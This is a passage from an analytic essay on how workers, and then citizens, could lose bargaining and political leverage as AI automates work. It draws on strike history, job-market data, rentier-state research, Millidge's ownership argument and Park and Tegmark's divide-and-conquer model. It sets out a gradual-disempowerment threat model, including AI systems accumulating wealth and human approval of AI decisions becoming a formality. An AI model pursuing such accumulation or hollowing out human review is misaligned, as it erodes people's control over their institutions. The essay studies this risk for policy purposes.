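There are few historical durations to check these numbers against. British miners went from victory to defeat in eleven years, legal protection gave American railway firemen roughly an extra decade, and Oregon's petrol attendants kept their legal protection for about half a century or more. If a new case were similar enough to belong with these three, each of the four would have a one-in-four chance of being the shortest and the same chance of being the longest. The new case would therefore have a 50 per cent chance of falling outside the range of the other three.

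Averaging only finished cases also underestimates how long leverage lasts, because it leaves out groups that still have it. American dockworkers, for example, still have leverage 70 years after the first container voyage. But historians write more about groups that held power for a long time than about those that lost it within months, which makes leverage look more durable than it usually is.

The cases are good evidence that stockpiles, contracts and divided unions matter, which is why the forecast includes contracts. But they can't show how many years a contract will add when the AI that could replace workers keeps improving at many kinds of work. Oil-fired power stations could replace coal, but they did not also get better every few months at mining, driving and accounting. This is the main problem with relying on the cases, and collecting more of them would not solve it.

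### Why leverage may rise first and end in steps

Leverage could grow for a while before these dates. As AI spreads, more of the economy depends on the people who build and maintain its equipment, so a strike by them does more economic damage each year. Binder expects that more people might work in factories during the early boom, because investors would be competing for machinery and construction workers before there were enough robots. The people making reducers could briefly become bottleneck workers.

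If the output that depends on a group doubles every year while machines and managers can cover a growing share of the group's work, the loss from a strike depends on whether the covered tasks are useful without the rest.

| Year | Output that depends on the group | Share of work the employer can cover | Loss if covered work can continue alone | Loss if every task is essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
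| 0 | 100 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 10% | 180 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 30% | 280 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 60% | 320 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 90% | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Dockworkers are closer to the fourth column, because an automated terminal can keep running while workers at the next one strike. Their leverage would peak and then decline over a few years. Technicians in a chip plant are closer to the last column. If robots could do every repair except one, and the line would eventually stop without it, the technicians would have more leverage than ever until a robot learned that repair. For such groups, subtracting half of B puts the end of leverage too early, but the end would come with almost no warning.

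The last essential tasks protect workers only if they are hard to learn. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people who had lost their other tasks could do the remaining ones. Those displaced people could also replace strikers. Electricians would have some protection because their training takes four or five years, but many people would apply for a job that takes a week to learn.

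Software makes the loss of human leverage more sudden. Once one robot can do a repair, its owner can copy the skill to every robot of the same type, so thousands of technicians in different countries could lose their leverage in the same month. Workers across a whole trade could lose leverage just as suddenly when a regulator approves robots for their work.

Contract protections end on set dates. The West Coast dockworkers' agreement expires in 2028, the East Coast one in 2030 and Samsung's bonus deal in 2035. At the midpoints of the fast ranges, dockworkers lose their leverage at the end of 2034 and chip technicians at the end of 2030. On that timeline, East Coast dockworkers could still threaten a damaging strike when they negotiate in 2030, and would have good reason to ask for guarantees lasting longer than six years. Samsung's technicians would lose their leverage more than four years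 before their deal expires.

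## Where the loss of human influence would begin

Under the fast view, chip technicians, dockworkers and electricians would lose their leverage between 2028 and 2039. People who have no union, whose work needs only software, and whose employers could manage without them for weeks would lose theirs sooner. New entrants to office work fit this description best.

### Why new office workers are the most exposed

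If all the junior analysts at a bank stayed home, the bank would lose little in the first week, because managers could postpone most reports and have software draft the urgent ones. Few office workers at private American firms belong to a union, so the analysts would probably never organise such a strike.

People looking for a first job have even less leverage, because they have no work to withhold. The agreements that protected dockworkers and railway firemen did not cover new recruits, and an office employer may not need an agreement at all, because it can leave posts empty when people retire. Nobody is dismissed, so workers have little to strike over.

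Experienced staff may even gain leverage for a while. If a law firm stops training juniors, fewer people will be able to replace its senior lawyers, so the seniors will have more bargaining power until AI can do their work too.

Low-paid workers are at risk as well as graduates. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 70 per cent of declining employment could be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport. They think the US economy could still create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But only about one in seven of the workers who have to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining.

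### The missing office jobs

The most detailed figures come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds retraining. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes its findings. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that employers never hired most of the missing workers.

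New entrants seem to have lost the most. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. The drop in those industries is modest. If the share were normally 20 per cent, it would now be between 18.4 and 19.4 per cent. But Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that some graduates, particularly those with computer science degrees, face a job market as tough as in a major recession.

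Output in the main white-collar industries kept growing over three years while employment in them shrank, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). A firm that produces more with fewer people is less vulnerable to losing a few of them.

All this fits the prediction that new office workers would lose leverage first, but it also fits an ordinary slowdown, in which firms usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. AI therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

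Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, doubts that over-hiring explains much of the shortfall. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier analysis, he notes that the information sector, which is closest to the technology industry, accounts for less than a tenth of it, while professional and business services account for about two-thirds. He also argues that a temporary cause should produce a shrinking gap, but the gap was still growing in early 2026. This second argument is weaker, because employment falls further behind a rising trend line whenever hiring is slower than before, for any reason.

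The estimate of missing jobs depends heavily on the choice of trend. Levanon's earlier estimate was 3 million, twice the November figure, because he extrapolated from the 2015–19 trend. The November report uses a longer period that includes the 2008–09 recession, which makes the trend less steep. The two estimates also seem to cover different industries, since Levanon's figures imply about 34.5 million existing jobs.

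Another explanation is offshoring. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes that US firms are expanding in India, where skilled staff cost much less. Levanon also blames a long-term oversupply of graduates, according to BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*. Employers may be changing entry-level jobs as well as cutting them. *AI Upends Entry-Level Job Market, Demanding Senior Skills From Day One* cites the accounting firm PwC's analysis of job advertisements. Among entry-level roles exposed to AI, those requiring skills such as leadership and judgement grew by 35 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while comparable roles without such requirements shrank by 10 per cent.

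AI is probably one cause among several, and its share can't be determined from the figures. The best evidence that AI plays a part is the difference between AI-heavy industries and the rest, since higher interest rates affect the whole economy, though not every industry equally. An American graduate loses about as much leverage to an office in Bangalore as to software, but the distinction matters a great deal for human leverage as a whole, because the staff in Bangalore can also organise and strike.

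### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that people who lose their bargaining position at work would eventually lose their political influence too, although the second loss is not automatic. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more. If AI systems did the work, the government could collect most of its money from a few companies, and schools would no longer increase its revenue.

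Drago and Laine compare this with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil. Such a government needs only enough workers to get the oil to the port. Some oil states still treat their people well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

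The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite for this comparison, think that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with welfare, while the others keep the money. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and use autonomous drones against an uprising.

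They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the oil version in other ways too. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, but AI would keep improving. An oil state still needs soldiers, officials and some oil workers, and its oil workers can strike, as Iran's did in 1978–79. A government that lived on income from automated data centres might have no such workers to fear.

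### What oil does to democracy

Researchers disagree about how far oil harms democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in poorer countries.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the link between natural resources and authoritarian rule in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods. Such comparisons can mislead, because an oil-producing country may have a dictator for reasons unrelated to oil, such as a state that was weak long before drilling began. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no evidence of a resource curse, as Andersen and Ross explain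 in a reply.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Ross finds that oil's effect on authoritarian rule appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oilfields from foreign companies and began to keep most of the income. An average over two centuries could hide an effect that existed for only the last 30 years. This would also fit Drago and Laine's argument, which concerns money that reaches the government without passing through its people.

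Researchers also use "resource curse" to mean different things. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, distinguish the claim that oil makes countries less democratic from the claim that it helps existing autocracies survive. Ross's conclusion supports the second claim, but people in rich democracies have more reason to worry about the first. Drago and Laine cite more reassuring evidence on that claim, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

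Norway is the usual example of a democracy that has survived oil wealth. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the government's revenue. The government still needs people to work and pay taxes, so Norway can't show whether a democracy would last if its government didn't need people's work or taxes. No other oil state can show this either, because all of them have depended on human soldiers and officials.

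### Votes and spending without work

Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep political influence after they stop working. They can't strike, yet politicians in most democracies are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. Displaced workers also keep their votes, and if AI displaced most workers, they would be a majority of the electorate. Voters can already restrict AI directly, as they did in the November 2026 ballot measures on data centres.

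People may also have time to respond. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow loss of influence would become easier to understand as it happened, whereas a sudden seizure of power might leave no time to act. He suggests that everyone could have an AI system that represents their political interests. He also thinks people could be better off handing many decisions to AI systems that reliably served them, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

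Votes are weakest at the beginning, when few people have lost anything. The 1.5 million missing jobs equal about 1 per cent of the votes cast in the 2024 presidential election. Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with job losses from AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). Pensioners live partly on taxes that working people pay. If those taxes had to come from AI companies, governments might hesitate to raise them. Drago and Laine expect countries that did so to fall behind their competitors. Sahoo (2026) speculates in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that people could go on voting after officials had come to rely on AI systems for the real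 decisions.

Consumers have influence too, since supermarkets and phone makers need customers with money. These companies might support payments to people who have lost their jobs. But each company keeps all the savings from cutting its own wage bill, while most of the lost spending hurts other companies. Drago and Laine add that an economy could grow without ordinary customers if companies and governments bought mainly from one another. A rich owner's attempt to colonise Mars, for example, could keep many factories busy.

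### Can people stay in control by owning the machines?

People who own the machines receive income from them even when nobody needs human work. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that ownership would keep people in charge. He compares humanity with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, yet within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their power, even in countries where nobody overthrew them.

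Millidge thinks this happened partly because valuable capital shifted from farmland to factories and railways, and landowners were slow to switch. Modern investors can spread their money across the stock market, but in a period of rapid change much of the growth comes from new companies that the public can't yet buy shares in. Some of the new wealth therefore goes to new owners. If AI systems could build up wealth of their own, even a small share would grow, because they would reinvest it.

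Suppose people own everything at first and the economy doubles ten times. With each doubling, a fixed share of the new wealth from people's capital goes to new owners, who keep all the growth on what they already own.

| Part of the new wealth that goes to new owners | People's wealth after ten doublings | People's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 970 times the original | 95% |
| 20% | About 360 times the original | 35% |
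| 50% | About 58 times the original | 6% |

A leak of 1 per cent would hardly matter for a long time. Millidge thinks the real figure would be much higher, since he guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new value today. In the last row, people are far richer but own very little of the economy. If output doubled every year, as Binder calculates it could, reaching that point would take ten years.

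The new owners in the Industrial Revolution were also people, which weakens the comparison. People would lose ownership of wealth to AI systems only if those systems could own property, which the law does not allow. Millidge himself sees little commercial reason to build AI systems that act for themselves. New human owners could still take most of the wealth, which would lead to the concentration of power that Davidson expects.

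Even secure ownership may give people little control. Shareholders usually know much less about a company than its managers do, and Millidge expects this gap to widen when AI systems run companies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form, the A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own, so that someone could be held responsible when an AI system does harm. But an A-corp's owners might understand few of its decisions.

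Ownership is also very unequal. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that AI could make this inequality permanent. If nobody could get ahead by working or starting a business, and everyone had equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes would grow at the same rate, and people who started with nothing would still have nothing.

For most people, voting is a better substitute for economic leverage than owning property. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power and thinks governments would probably share some of the wealth. A government could also give every citizen shares in AI companies, but people would need enough political influence to make it do so.

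### Is policy to blame rather than technology?

The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank that favours stronger unions, argues that deliberate policies, not technology, caused workers' losses in recent decades. Its examples include letting employers obstruct unions, leaving the minimum wage unchanged for long periods and tolerating high unemployment. Changing jobs is difficult for workers, so employers have some power to hold down wages, and policy can strengthen or weaken that power.

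Its best example is the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity grew faster. Unemployment was unusually low, and typical workers' wages rose strongly. In the 2010s, by contrast, some employers used software to reject applicants who had been out of work for more than six months. The institute argues that banning the software would only have moved jobs from some unemployed people to others, because there were too few jobs. Long-term unemployment fell quickly once the economy recovered.

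Acemoglu and Restrepo, however, estimate that automation caused about half of the growth in wage inequality between groups of US workers. Both accounts may be partly right, since automation hurts wages more where workers lack a union or other good jobs to move to. The British miners' defeat also supports the institute's view, since it depended on government planning as well as oil-fired power stations.

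The late 1990s are a less useful guide to AI that can do most work, because the internet created plenty of work that only people could do. The institute wrote early in the AI boom and accepted that AI might be different, though it saw no evidence of that yet.

A government could keep employment high by funding jobs itself. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Parents might well prefer human teachers for a long time. Drago and Laine reply that this preference would not save the jobs if the government no longer had an economic reason to fund schools. Teachers can still cause a lot of disruption by striking, but their jobs would depend on voters' willingness to pay for them.

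### Why threatened groups may not help one another

AI is likely to displace people one group at a time, so at any moment most workers will still have their jobs. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents a mathematical model of why these workers might not help the people who have already lost their jobs.

In the model, a movement that wants to stop AI replacing people fights a series of battles against a movement that wants to replace them. The first movement is split into m parts and the second into n parts, and s measures how strong the second is compared with the first. The first movement wins the whole conflict if it gets n battles ahead before it falls m battles behind. Its chance of doing so is

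q = (1 − ρᵐ) / (1 − ρᵐ⁺ⁿ), where ρ = sm/n

or m/(m + n) if ρ is exactly 1. Suppose the opponents are five times as strong and split into ten parts, perhaps ten AI companies. A united workers' movement then has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If it splits in two, the chance falls to 17 per cent, and if it splits in three, to about 1 per cent. Unity matters less against a weaker opponent. If the two sides are equally strong, three parts do slightly better than one, because a divided movement can survive losing a battle.

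Uniting has a cost, such as lost pay during a sympathy strike. A worker whose job is still safe gains from joining only if

(q₁ − q₀) × b / (eʳ − 1) > c

Here q₁ and q₀ are the chances of winning with and without greater unity, b is the worker's yearly benefit from winning, and c is the cost of joining. The discount rate, r, is higher for people who care less about the future. Suppose winning is really worth $3,000 a year to each worker, and the movement is deciding whether to unite its two halves.

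| The worker's outlook | The most the worker would pay to unite |
|---|---|
| Patient (r = 0.1) and well informed | About $9,500 |
| Impatient (r = 0.5) | About $1,500 |
| Thinks AI threatens only $500 a year | About $1,600 |
| Thinks the opponents are 20 times as strong | About $14 |
| Thinks the opponents are no stronger | Nothing |
| Expects to gain from AI | Nothing |

Despair and complacency have almost the same effect. Park and Tegmark give the example of digital artists. In 2022, some of them decided that warnings about AI art were exaggerated. A year later, image generators had improved so much that many artists lost income.

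The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it lets any single member veto greater unity, whereas most unions need only a majority. Park and Tegmark support the model with statements by technology executives and examples from wars and corporate campaigns, which they chose because they fit it, so this is weak evidence that real movements behave as the model predicts.

Treating the labor movement's strength as fixed is too optimistic, because each group of workers that loses its jobs to automation can no longer strike in support of the next.

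Some workers who refuse to help may also be right about their interests. Data-centre electricians are earning more because of AI, and even under the fast view they may have years of high pay ahead. Office workers would have to offer them something in return for their help, such as support for the electricians' job guarantees. Unlike the Los Angeles watchmen and dockworkers, junior analysts and electricians don't share a union.

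### Early signs

Several kinds of data could show human influence shrinking before elections or living standards did. Each could also change for innocent reasons.

| Sign | What to measure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| New entrants stay shut out | Entry-level hiring in AI-heavy industries after interest rates fall | Firms moving work abroad |
| Employers buy time | Contracts with large raises but no job guarantees | An unusually profitable year |
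| Human approval becomes a formality | How often reviewers overrule AI recommendations | Better recommendations |
| Governments need fewer taxpayers | The share of revenue that comes from company profits | Foreign companies moving profits to low-tax countries |
| Strikes stop working | Lost output compared with the share of staff on strike | Large stockpiles |

Drago and Laine propose tracking where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's revenue. A shift from the OECD pattern towards the Saudi one would suggest that governments were becoming less dependent on people's work. But this sign would probably come late, because income tax revenue falls only after many people have lost pay.

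Strikes could give an earlier warning. If 30 per cent of a plant's staff walk out and output falls by 60 per cent, the ratio of lost output to absent staff is 2, which suggests that the strikers hold a chokepoint. If output falls by only 3 per cent, the ratio is 0.1. One low ratio is weak evidence that workers have lost leverage, since the strikers may have chosen a bad moment or the employer may have been using up its stocks. A steady fall in the ratio over several strikes at similar plants would be much stronger evidence, especially if the employer had no more stock or outside help than before.

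Governments rarely publish figures that would allow this comparison. They usually count the working days lost in strikes, which can fall because workers are content or because they no longer expect to win. The comparison would also require companies to report their output during each dispute.

Even the strike ratio would give little warning in a chip plant, where workers could lose their leverage suddenly. Trial shifts with nobody in the plant would be a better sign. If Samsung ran a production line for several weeks without staff or visiting technicians, its workers would know that their next strike might not stop the line.
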